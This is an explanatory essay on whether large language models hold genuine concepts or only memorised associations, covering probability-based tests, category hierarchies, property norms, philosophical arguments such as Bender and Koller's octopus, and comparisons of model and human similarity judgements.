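# Do large language models have concepts or only memorised associations? Tests of category hierarchy and distinguishing features

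## What concepts, hierarchies and distinguishing features are

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of writing continues by training on a very large body of text. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about categories well. They can state that a robin is a bird and that birds are animals, and can usually list what the members of a category have in common. Researchers disagree about how the models produce these answers. Some hold that the models have formed concepts, meaning general representations that group many instances and support sorting, inference and description. Others suspect that the models have only learned which words and statements tend to appear in text.

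Two marks of conceptual structure are well suited to testing. One is knowledge of hierarchy, such as that a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. The other is knowledge of the features that distinguish closely related categories, such as the tails that most monkeys have and apes lack.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, the developers' software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually follows. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the penalty would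 be slightly smaller next time. Chatbots go through further training on example conversations and on ratings of their answers, but they still produce text token by token from such probabilities.

This procedure does not specify how the model should arrive at a good prediction. Assigning a high probability to "bird" after "A robin is a" lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the model has stored that sentence or derives the word from something more general.

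The probabilities also give researchers a way to examine a model without putting a question to it. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Because such products become extremely small, researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In a made-up example, a model gives "has" a probability of 0.2 after "A monkey", then "a" 0.5, then "tail" 0.1. The probability of the whole phrase "has a tail" is the product, 0.01, and its natural logarithm is about −4.6. If the probability of "tail" after "An ape has a" is only 0.02 and the other two stay the same, the phrase gets 0.002, or about −6.2. The model correctly gives "has a tail" a higher (less negative) score for the monkey than for the ape.

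The comparison covers only the phrase about the tail, not the noun, because a rare animal name would lower the score of the whole sentence for reasons unrelated to tails. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), a large collection of test sentences, holds the property phrase constant and compares its log-probability after different nouns. Two sentences that differ in one respect are called a minimal pair. For older models such as BERT, which learn to fill in blanks rather than continue a text, researchers compute a substitute score by blanking out words.

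A language model turns text into probabilities for the next token through a series of layers, often several dozen. The model first looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Each layer then revises these lists using the other tokens in the text. A word's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. The starting list for "ape" is the same in "the ape climbed down" and "children ape their parents", but the hidden states a few layers up can differ because those layers have used the surrounding words. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's numbers. If a model has anything like a concept of an ape, there should be traces of it in these hidden states or in the parameters that produce them.

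### Concepts and taxonomies

Psychologists and philosophers have never fully agreed on what a concept is. Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024), in *What we mean when we say semantic*, brought together 52 scholars to write a common glossary, and 98% of them endorsed its definition of "concept". It defines a concept as a fairly stable unit of knowledge in long-term memory that "captures commonalities and distinctions" among things and lets a learner apply information to new instances without learning each one separately. Hierarchies organise the commonalities, while the distinctions separate categories such as monkeys and apes. Transfer to new instances is harder to observe because it shows only in cases the learner has not met before.

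Generalising from one object to similar ones does not require words. Reilly and colleagues cite experiments in which nine-month-old infants discovered that a toy wailed when they tipped it. The infants then tipped other toys that shared some of its properties, but not dissimilar ones.

The theories behind the definition differ on what a person stores. In the classical theory, which goes back to the ancient Greeks, a concept is a definition, such as "unmarried man" for bachelor. Few concepts have such neat definitions, and the standard counterexample is Wittgenstein's, "game". Prototype theory replaces the definition with a list of features, each weighted by how often it has occurred with the concept. In exemplar theory there is no list, and a person decides whether something is a dog by comparing it with remembered dogs. Exemplar theory matters for the argument about language models because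 it allows a concept to consist of stored cases and a way of comparing them. Failing to extend what it has stored would therefore be evidence against a model's having concepts, but storage alone would not.

Marina Bedny, a member of the group, objected that the definition relies too heavily on features. Bedny argues that even young children understand dogs through a rough theory of biology, in which dogs come from other dogs and, unlike chairs and rocks, eat, breathe and grow. If Bedny is right, a system could get the hierarchy and features of animals correct and still lack part of the concept people have of them.

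A taxonomy is a tree of categories in which each category is a kind of the one directly above it, called its parent or, in linguistics, its hypernym. The best-known taxonomy of English words is WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) place a noun x under y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation is transitive, so if an oak is a tree and a tree is a plant, an oak is a plant. It also runs only one way, since a tree is not a kind of oak. Co-occurrence, the count of how often two words appear near each other, has no such direction, because the count for "oak" and "tree" is the same in either order.

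A canary is a finch, a passerine, a bird, a vertebrate and an animal. Miller and colleagues found that such chains seldom have more than about ten levels, many of them technical terms that few speakers use. The chains are useful because a category's properties pass down to its members, which is called property inheritance. Someone who learns that a friend has bought a collie called Rex can infer that Rex is an animal and has hair.

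Monkeys and apes, for example, both belong to the parent category of primates and are near neighbours, concepts that share most of their features. Open English Wordnet, which continues the Princeton database, defines monkeys as "any of various long-tailed primates", excluding prosimians such as lemurs. Visual Thesaurus, using wording from WordNet, defines an ape as "any of various primates with short tails or no tail at all". But the anthropologist Hawks points out in *How did English come to have different words for "ape" and "monkey"?* that until the twentieth century "ape" could refer to any monkey or primate. If a model is trained on older books as well as recent ones, some of its training text will therefore not distinguish the two words in this way.

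A person who knows only that both animals are primates may be unable to tell them apart. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* to argue that tests of isolated facts miss conceptual structure. Conversely, a child at a zoo may sort the animals correctly by their tails without ever having heard the word "primate".

### Shared and distinguishing features

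In WordNet, a category inherits all the features of its parent and adds at least one that separates it from the parent and its siblings. A maple has all the features of a tree, but differs from other trees in the hardness of its wood, the shape of its leaves and how people use its sap. Miller and colleagues sort such features into attributes (a canary is small and yellow), parts (it has a beak and wings) and functions (it sings and flies).

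A distinguishing feature is one that only one of two similar concepts has. WordNet is a poor source for these features. In 1993, its editors had coded the hierarchy and parts as links between entries, but attributes and functions appeared only in the wording of definitions, if at all. A test built from the links will therefore mostly test hierarchy.

To study features, researchers use property norms, which are lists that psychologists collect by asking people to describe things. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, recruited 123 speakers of British English and reported results for 638 concepts. Thirty people saw each concept word and wrote down at least five features for it. The researchers then merged different wordings of the same idea, such as "lives in the sea" and "lives in the ocean", and kept every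 feature that at least two people had given. For "turtle", 23 people wrote that it has a shell, eight that it is green, four that it has a tail, and one that it is cold-blooded.

All turtles are cold-blooded, but people asked to list a turtle's features may leave this out, because they list what comes to mind and what seems worth saying. A feature's absence from the norms therefore does not mean that the animal lacks it. Misra and colleagues note that people had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals in these norms. A test that treated unlisted features as false would count a model as wrong if it attributed breathing to the other 146. Misra and colleagues extended the lists by hand before using them to build their test sentences.

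Devereux and colleagues call a feature shared if it occurs in three or more concepts, and distinctive if it occurs in only one or two. They counted features that at least five people had produced, for 415 concepts that also appear in an earlier, widely used set of norms. Each concept had an average of about 11 shared features and 3.4 distinctive ones. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, describe the usual view among psychologists that shared features such as wings unite a category like birds, while distinctive features such as a cow's udder separate closely related members of a category.

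Whether a feature distinguishes a thing depends on what the thing is compared with, so a distinguishing feature is not quite the same as a distinctive feature in this statistical sense. Having a tail is common among animals and so counts as a shared feature, but it separates monkeys from apes. In the earlier norms, for example, "dandelion" was the only flower, so even "is a flower" came out as unique to it. Devereux and colleagues added buttercups, daisies and other flowers to fix this.

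The norms also contain little information about hierarchy. Psychologists normally remove answers such as "is a bird" before analysing the features, because they don't consider a category label a true feature. Antal and de Almeida kept categories and features separate by asking for an object's name, its general category and three features. They showed 260 line drawings to 100 people and collected more responses per object than earlier English norms did, but asking each person for only three features leaves little room for less obvious ones.

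### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Suppose that a model gives a high probability to "primate" after "A monkey is a kind of". At least three accounts would explain it.

A language model that says monkeys are primates may have memorised the statement, meaning that it reproduces a particular statement or pairing from training without extending it to unseen cases. It may instead rely on surface association, a tendency to link words because they occur together, regardless of how the things they name are related. Or it may have formed an abstraction, a representation of monkeys and primates that carries over to cases absent from its training text.

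Surface associations are especially poor at distinguishing closely related concepts. "Monkey" and "ape" occur in similar texts, about jungles, zoos and evolution, so words associated with one tend to be associated with the other. Even the sentence "apes have no tails" strengthens the association between "ape" and "tail" if association depends only on which words occur together.

To separate the accounts, a test needs cases where their predictions differ, such as statements about an invented animal. A model should give "has a tail" a higher probability after "A wug is a monkey. Therefore, a wug" than after "A wug is an ape. Therefore, a wug". "Wug" is a pseudoword, an invented word with which the model should have few or no prior associations, so the model can't rely on a stored sentence about wugs. It could still rely on how strongly "has a tail" is associated with "monkey" or "ape", which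 appears a few words earlier.

Misra and colleagues rule out that shortcut by adding a distractor. For this pair, their design compares "A wug is a monkey. A dax is an ape. Therefore, a wug has a tail" with the same text ending in "a dax has a tail". Both "monkey" and "ape" now precede each ending, so the mere presence of "monkey" no longer favours the right answer, and a model must keep track of which invented animal belongs to which category. The table gives the predictions in their simplest form.

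| Case | Stored statements | Surface associations | Abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact: a monkey is a primate | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Near neighbour: monkeys have tails, apes do not | Correct if the training text made the point often enough, otherwise a guess | Unreliable, because the two nouns occur in similar text | Correct, even for features that writers seldom mention |
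| Invented animal: a wug is a monkey | A guess | About as good as with the ordinary nouns | Correct |
| Misleading context: a wug is a monkey, a dax is an ape | A guess | Close to a tie, or a leaning towards the nearest animal name | Correct, in whatever order the animals appear |

The first row shows why a correct answer to a familiar question cannot settle whether a model has abstractions or only stored statements. Evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If both kinds of model would get "A monkey is a primate" right 95% of the time, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. If a model with abstractions would be right about invented animals 90% of the time and a model with stored statements 50%, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of abstractions by 1.8, and ten independent correct answers multiply them by more than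 300. These figures are illustrative, and real test items are rarely independent, but even a thousand correct answers about familiar facts would barely change the odds.

The harder tests can also be ambiguous. A model might have a sound abstraction of apes but fail the last row because it lost track of which invented name went with which animal. A model could also pass by following a shallow rule, such as always favouring the animal introduced first. Misra and colleagues guard against this by placing the distractor sometimes before the relevant sentence and sometimes after it. They also rotate four nonsense words so that the quirks of one cannot determine the result.

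The three hypotheses are also not mutually exclusive. A model could have an abstraction for birds, which people write about often, but have memorised only scattered statements about an obscure family of beetles. Abstractions may also be built from associations. Reilly and colleagues define abstraction as a process that derives general ideas from similarities in experience, language or other concepts.

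Research on people has run into the same mixture. Miller and colleagues recount experiments from 1969 by Collins and Quillian, in which people took the least time to confirm that a canary can sing, longer to confirm that it can fly, and longest to confirm that it has skin. Collins and Quillian concluded that people store singing with canaries, flight with birds and skin with animals, and search higher in the hierarchy when they need to. Later results fitted this theory badly. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although the theory places both directly under "bird". Many psychologists gave up the theory, but Miller and colleagues kept the idea of inheritance and questioned whether reaction times measure it. They also allowed that a person who has often inferred that a canary has a beak may come to store that fact with the canary as well.

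Exceptions make it hard for a model to avoid combining general expectations about a category with facts about particular members. Most birds fly, but penguins do not. A model that assumed every bird species flies would get penguins wrong, and a model that only stored individual statements would have no basis for judging whether a newly described finch flies.

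## Philosophical arguments about whether text can give a model concepts

Tests with finches and wugs can reveal concepts only if a language model is able to have them. Some linguists and philosophers argue that a model trained on text cannot, however well it answers, because text leaves out the things that words are about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known version of this argument. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

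### The argument from form

Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Each pair in M links an expression to an intent it can evoke, and understanding an expression means recovering the intent. Expressions have conventional meanings as well, which stay the same in every context. These meanings also connect to things outside language, because there has to be a way to check whether a sentence is true of the world.

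With these definitions, the argument that language models have no concepts goes as follows:

1. A language model learns only from text, and text is form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover that relation.
4. So a model that learns only from text does not learn what words mean.
5. To have the concept of an ape, a system needs a representation that is about apes, and this takes the same link to the world that meaning does.
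6. So a model that learns only from text has no concept of an ape, or of anything else.

Bender and Koller argue for steps 1 to 4. Their paper is about meaning, and the conclusion about concepts needs step 5 as an extra premise. Someone could therefore accept everything they wrote and still think a language model sorts animals using general representations.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller support premise 3 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

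O manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it has seen similar wording in messages about mangoes and nails, so it repeats B's reply to those, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this reply, but only because A assumes that somebody meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon, and O cannot help.

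Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. They sent the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Bender and Koller had argued that more text would not help the octopus, because people keep finding new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That assumes O can only memorise. An octopus that had worked out general patterns in what A and B say about weapons could give a useful answer to a message it had never seen.

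In the other part of the thought experiment, O is shown a coconut and a mango. However well it replies to messages, it could not say which was which, because it has never connected either word to an object. This is a real gap, but O could still have a good deal of conceptual structure. It already treats "coconut" and "mango" as similar, and it might learn that whatever A and B say about fruit in general, they accept about mangoes. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn similarities between words from form alone, and perhaps even graphs of the relations between them, but they don't count these as meaning.

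Bender and Koller also describe two narrower cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that both tests are unfair because nothing in the training data connects the code to its results or the words to the pictures, and they say this is their point.

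Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from the tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. They also exempt models that learn from photos paired with text, or from sentences that people have labelled as following from one another. These exemptions narrow Premise 1. Today's chatbots learn from people's ratings of their answers, and many learn from images, so strictly speaking the argument applies only to the earlier stage of their training.

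### Borrowed reference

Another objection to premise 3 is that other speakers can supply the link to the world. According to theories of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses leads back to the occasion when someone first gave it that name. Later speakers can refer to the thing without having encountered it or knowing much about it. A child who thinks that apes have long tails is wrong about apes, which is possible only if the child's word "ape" refers to them.

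Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to extend Kripke's account of how names refer to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way as ours if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. But Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the person they got it from did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Koch replies that the design of language models can take the place of this intention, because developers build them to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement, since people can pass on a name by mechanical repetition.

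If this argument works, it shows that a model can refer to things, which requires less than having concepts of them. The child refers to apes while getting their distinguishing feature wrong, and a model might do the same for every animal it mentions. Its sentences would be about apes, but it might still have no general representation of them.

### Concepts as inferential roles

A different reply is that at least part of a concept's content lies in its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call inferentialism or conceptual role semantics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the concept "bachelor", which nobody has without grasping its connections to "man" and "unmarried". Piantadosi and Hill, whose version Millière and Buckner discuss, point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although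 it refers to nothing in the world. People rely on such connections whenever they write, so text contains a lot of evidence about them.

If inferentialism is right, being able to infer "primate" and "has no tail" from "ape" is part of having the concept of an ape. Premise 5 is then too strong, and a test of hierarchy or distinguishing features tests for the concept itself. Someone who accepts premise 5 will think the same test measures skill with words.

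Inferentialism has well-known problems. If every inference contributes to a concept, then a person who learns that gibbons are apes acquires a different concept of an ape, and a child and a zoologist who seem to disagree about apes are really talking about different things. Ned Block, who developed one version of the theory, also required a concept's role to connect with perception and action, which a text-only system lacks. A high probability for "primate" after "An ape is a" may also reflect an association between the words rather than an inference. Philosophical argument can't settle which it is, because that depends on what happens inside a particular model.

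### The generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that having concepts involves being able to recombine them. Under his generality constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that a penguin is swimming and that a canary is yellow must also be able to think that a penguin is yellow, even if that thought is false or silly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this requirement free recombinability and says that many theorists accept it.

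The constraint separates concepts from stored statements. With 100 animals and 50 properties, there are 5,000 possible thoughts of the form "a is F". A system that stored each thought separately would need 5,000 entries, and losing one would not affect the others. A system that recombined its concepts would need only 150 concepts and a way to join them.

Being able to produce a sentence does not satisfy the constraint, because a language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including nonsense. The model would have to reason with the thought that the sentence expresses. For example, if told to suppose that apes have tails and monkeys do not, it should conclude that a gorilla has a tail and a baboon does not, while still classifying both as primates. It should also be able to return to the actual facts when the supposition ends.

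Philosophers disagree about how much recombination to require. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) applies the constraint to a simple learning program and finds that its concepts recombine only partly, since each applies to several objects but not to everything. According to the paper, Peter Carruthers considers such partial recombination enough for genuine conceptual thought. A model that could reason about tails, wings and feathers across all familiar animals, but could not do so when asked to suppose that a teapot has feathers, would fail Evans's version but might pass a weaker one.

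Researchers have tested recombination by training networks on artificial data in which, for example, a word appears only as the subject of a sentence, and then testing them on sentences in which it is the object. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, get nearly everything right when putting known words into familiar sentence structures. The transformers fail almost completely on structures missing from the training data, although later work traced some of these failures to quirks in the tests' answer format. The success with known words is more relevant to Evans's constraint.

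Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the design of neural networks makes it hard for them to recombine concepts. Networks store information in lists of numbers, with no separate symbols that can be reused in different thoughts. In their view, a network could recombine concepts only by imitating a system of symbols.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, offer evidence that networks develop such structure in training. They treat a sentence as a set of fillers (its words) in roles (its positions), so "the spy helped the poet" has "spy" as subject and "poet" as object. Each filler and role gets its own list of numbers, f or r, and the whole sentence becomes W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. This formula multiplies every number in a filler's list by every number in its role's list (⊗), adds the results for all the pairs (Σ), and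 uses W and b to match the scale and layout of the model's hidden states. They found this structure in seven language models. In GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model, they replaced the hidden states for the input with the formula's output on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, and accuracy differed from the model's own by at most 2.4%. They also edited single pairings. When they moved "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" from the object to the subject, the model continued as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, such changes worked 90% of the time on average. In five of the six tasks, the formula did clearly better than chance on pairings left out when fitting it, which would be hard to explain if the model stored each pairing as a separate unit. This is strong evidence against the premise that networks have no structured representations. But the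 roles are mostly positions in sentences, lists and sums, so the result does not show whether "ape" stands for anything general. McCoy and colleagues also note that a network might build these structures only for combinations it met in training, and still fail on new ones.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding rather than asking a single yes-or-no question. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and the tiers differ in what the model connects.

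Beckmann and Queloz describe conceptual understanding as a tier of understanding that connects different appearances of the same thing. Their main example is a concept vector, or feature, that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active when a text mentioned or merely described the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also when the model received a picture of the bridge. Its strongest activations occurred only for the bridge itself. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also place connections such as the one from "cat" to "mammal" in this tier, because such connections are part of the concept's content.

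State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts by facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also involve tracking changes. Othello-GPT, a small model, was trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, but researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its hidden states. When they changed the colour of a disc in those hidden states, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

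Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition in which the numbers wrap around after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined its parameters and found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles on a circle and add them by rotation. The network moved from memorising to this method only when training also penalised large parameters, which favours compact solutions over long lists of stored answers.

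Category knowledge could belong to more than one of these tiers. A model that linked "robin" to "bird" and separately stored that robins, finches and owls have feathers would have concepts and facts. A mechanism that applied any property of birds to everything the model represented as a bird would be closer to a principle. The addition experiment shows that a network can move from memorisation to a rule, but it used a tiny model and a problem with one exact solution, whereas generalisations about birds have exceptions, such as penguins, which cannot fly.

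Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model rarely relies on one mechanism at a time. When Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway raises the probability of sports in general based on the words "plays" and "sport", while another links Jordan to basketball. To add 36 and 59, the model combines a rough estimate of the total, about 92, with separate calculations of the last digit. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. People also use shortcuts, but in their view people can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases.

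When a model combines several mechanisms, a cruder one can override a sound one. Researchers found a part of a model that handled the logical form of syllogisms correctly, yet the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions". Millière and Buckner note that people show the same bias, so it doesn't distinguish models from people very well. Similarly, a model might have a good abstraction of apes and still answer a question about them from a memorised sentence, or from both at once. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has the abstraction or used it.

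### Disagreements about words and disagreements about facts

In a survey cited in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023), 51% of researchers agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as non-trivial, so some who gave opposite answers may have expected the same things of future models.

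Millière and Buckner survey a wide range of positions. Titus, a sceptic like Bender and Koller, argues that the statistics of text explain models' behaviour better than meaning does. Lederman and Mahowald regard models as a cultural technology whose output has meaning because it derives from what people wrote. Mollo and Millière go further and argue that training on human ratings can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because the ratings reward factual accuracy. Cappelen and Dever go furthest, and think that if we naturally describe a model as answering questions, we are justified in crediting it with the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

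Some of this dispute is about words. Bender and Koller could agree with Lederman and Mahowald that a text-only model has never seen an ape, that it learned the word from people who had, and that readers find its sentences about apes meaningful. They would disagree only about whether to call the model's output meaningful in its own right, and no experiment with invented animals would help settle that. Millière and Buckner find the same problem with "reasoning", which some philosophers restrict to beings that take their premises to support their conclusions and others apply to much simpler processes.

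Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that three common descriptions of a language model, as a sequence predictor, a collection of circuits, and something like a mind, describe the same facts at different levels. In Kelly's view, "pattern matching" correctly describes what training rewards but does not explain how the trained model does it, just as "gravity acting on water" is true of a river but does not explain its course. Millière and Buckner also deny that training a model to predict tokens means it can do nothing else.

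Kelly is right that these descriptions can all be true together, but whether models have concepts or only memorised associations is still a real question. Two people could agree on every definition and still disagree about how a model works, such as whether it stores "monkeys have tails" as a separate statement or derives it from something more general. The view that structure learned from word statistics is not conceptual combines a factual claim about where the structure comes from with a decision about what to call it.

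### Criteria for experiments

Millière and Buckner set out conditions for saying that a model represents something, as do Beckmann and Queloz. Most of these conditions can also be tested in experiments on apes and monkeys.

The model's hidden states must carry the information that distinguishes apes from monkeys. To test this, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell whether a sentence is about an ape or a monkey, and then try it on new sentences. The probe should also work on descriptions that avoid both words, such as "the largest living primate", which is the gorilla. Beckmann and Queloz warn that the choice of contrasting examples matters. A probe trained on sentences about apes and bridges might detect animals in general, so a test of whether the model distinguishes apes from monkeys needs contrasting sentences about monkeys.

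The model must also use the information. If an intervention changes the hidden state from ape to monkey, the probability of "has a tail" should rise and that of "is a primate" should stay about the same. A probe alone cannot show that the model uses the information, because a model may carry information that does not affect its answers. The model must use the information for more than one kind of question, since some models define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

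A representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that gorillas have tails. If a probe classifies the hidden state as "monkey", and changing that state to "ape" removes the tail from the answer, then the model had probably misclassified the gorilla. If the probe already classifies the state as "ape", the model classified the gorilla correctly and the error has another source, perhaps what the model associates with apes.

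Finally, a model must be able to recombine what it has learned. If it has learned that a wug is an ape, it should apply to wugs whatever it treats as true of apes in general, including a property that the experimenter made up in the previous sentence.

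## Comparing how models and people group things

Psychologists cannot observe a person's concepts directly, so they often ask which things the person finds alike. One answer, such as that a turtle is more like a crocodile than a hammer, reveals very little, but a few thousand answers show how people organise animals and tools. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions, or compare its hidden states for different words, and then check whether the model groups things as people do.

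### From judgements to distances

In a triad task, a person sees a reference item and two options, and picks the option more like the reference. Suppose the reference is a turtle, the options are a crocodile and a snake, and the person picks the crocodile. A computer program gives each animal a position in space, at first a random one, and predicts choices from the distances between them. Leaving out a small constant, one common rule is:

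P(crocodile) = d(turtle, snake)² / [d(turtle, crocodile)² + d(turtle, snake)²]

Here d is the distance between two animals. If the turtle starts 2 units from the crocodile and 1 unit from the snake, the program gives the person's choice a probability of 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, as in language model training, or about 1.6. To reduce it, the program moves the turtle towards the crocodile and away from the snake. Once the distances are 1 and 2, the probability is 0.8 and the penalty about 0.2. Other triads move the turtle in other directions, so the program searches for the positions that best fit all the answers.

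Thirty items can form 12,180 different triads, but the program needs only a fraction of them. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) estimates the minimum by multiplying the number of items by the number of dimensions of the space and by the base-2 logarithm of the number of items. For thirty items in three dimensions, that is about 440 triads.

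The result is a similarity structure, a set of distances between every pair of items. Two structures can have the same shape but differ in scale or orientation, like two maps of one country. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and rescales one structure to fit the other as closely as possible. It then gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

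The distances between items in a similarity structure can show whether a model sorts things into roughly the categories people use, and whether it does so consistently. But they leave out much of what a concept contains. Like co-occurrence counts, distances have no direction, so they cannot record that oaks are a kind of tree rather than trees a kind of oak. They can show that monkeys are close to apes, but not that tails distinguish them.

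### Agreement between methods

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested consistency with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three methods to estimate how similar people consider these items. The feature method used lists that Dutch-speaking Belgians had written in an earlier study, in which four other people judged which features each item had. Items that shared more features counted as closer. For the triad method, 18 Americans made 200 choices each. Ten other Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

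The three structures largely matched, despite the differences in task, language and country. The fit was 0.96 between features and triads, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triads and ratings.

Each method has its own sources of error. People who list features leave out what seems too obvious to mention, ratings depend on how someone uses the scale, and triad judgments depend on which alternatives appear together. Such different errors would not push the distances towards the same pattern, so when the methods agree, the most likely reason is that people draw on the same knowledge in all three tasks.

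However, the choice of items makes agreement easier, because any method that separates reptiles from tools will get most of the large distances right. The structures from triads and ratings showed little detail within each group, so the fit between them does little to show whether people consistently find a turtle closer to a tortoise than to a cobra.

Suresh and colleagues then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 listed features for each item and then answered a yes-or-no question about every combination of item and feature, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. It also judged the same triads that people had seen, and it rated every pair of items. The table shows how much of the variation in people's distances each of GPT-3's structures explained.

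| GPT-3's task | People's features | People's triads | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triads | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The structures derived from GPT-3's features and triads resembled people's, but the structure derived from its ratings did not. Its ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its own features and triads. Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may lack a conceptual "core", a stable body of knowledge behind its answers. They noted that a word's hidden states depend on the surrounding text, so changing the task could change how the model organises the items.

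The figures support a narrower conclusion, that most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from its ratings. Its features and triads accounted for 72% of the variation in each other, the same as the lowest figure for people. GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale. FLAN-XXL, a Google model, separated living from non-living things in its triads but not in its ratings, so it must have some representation of the distinction even if it fails to apply it in every task. The comparison also favoured people because their structures combined answers from many individuals, which smooths out individual errors, whereas GPT-3 was a single respondent.

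Suresh and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step made their answers more like people's, but made only some of the models more consistent. GPT-3 is long out of date, and the study is mainly interesting for its method. Comparing a model's answers across tasks tests whether they draw on one body of knowledge, which a high score on a single task cannot show.

### Category boundaries and typicality

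Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared people's judgements with models' internal states rather than with the models' answers. They digitised three psychological studies from the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people rate an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a less typical one.

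Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models, from small ones like BERT to models with around 70 billion parameters. They examined the fixed list of numbers each model starts with for a word, and the model's hidden states in the sentence "This is a robin." They could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the developers do not release these numbers.

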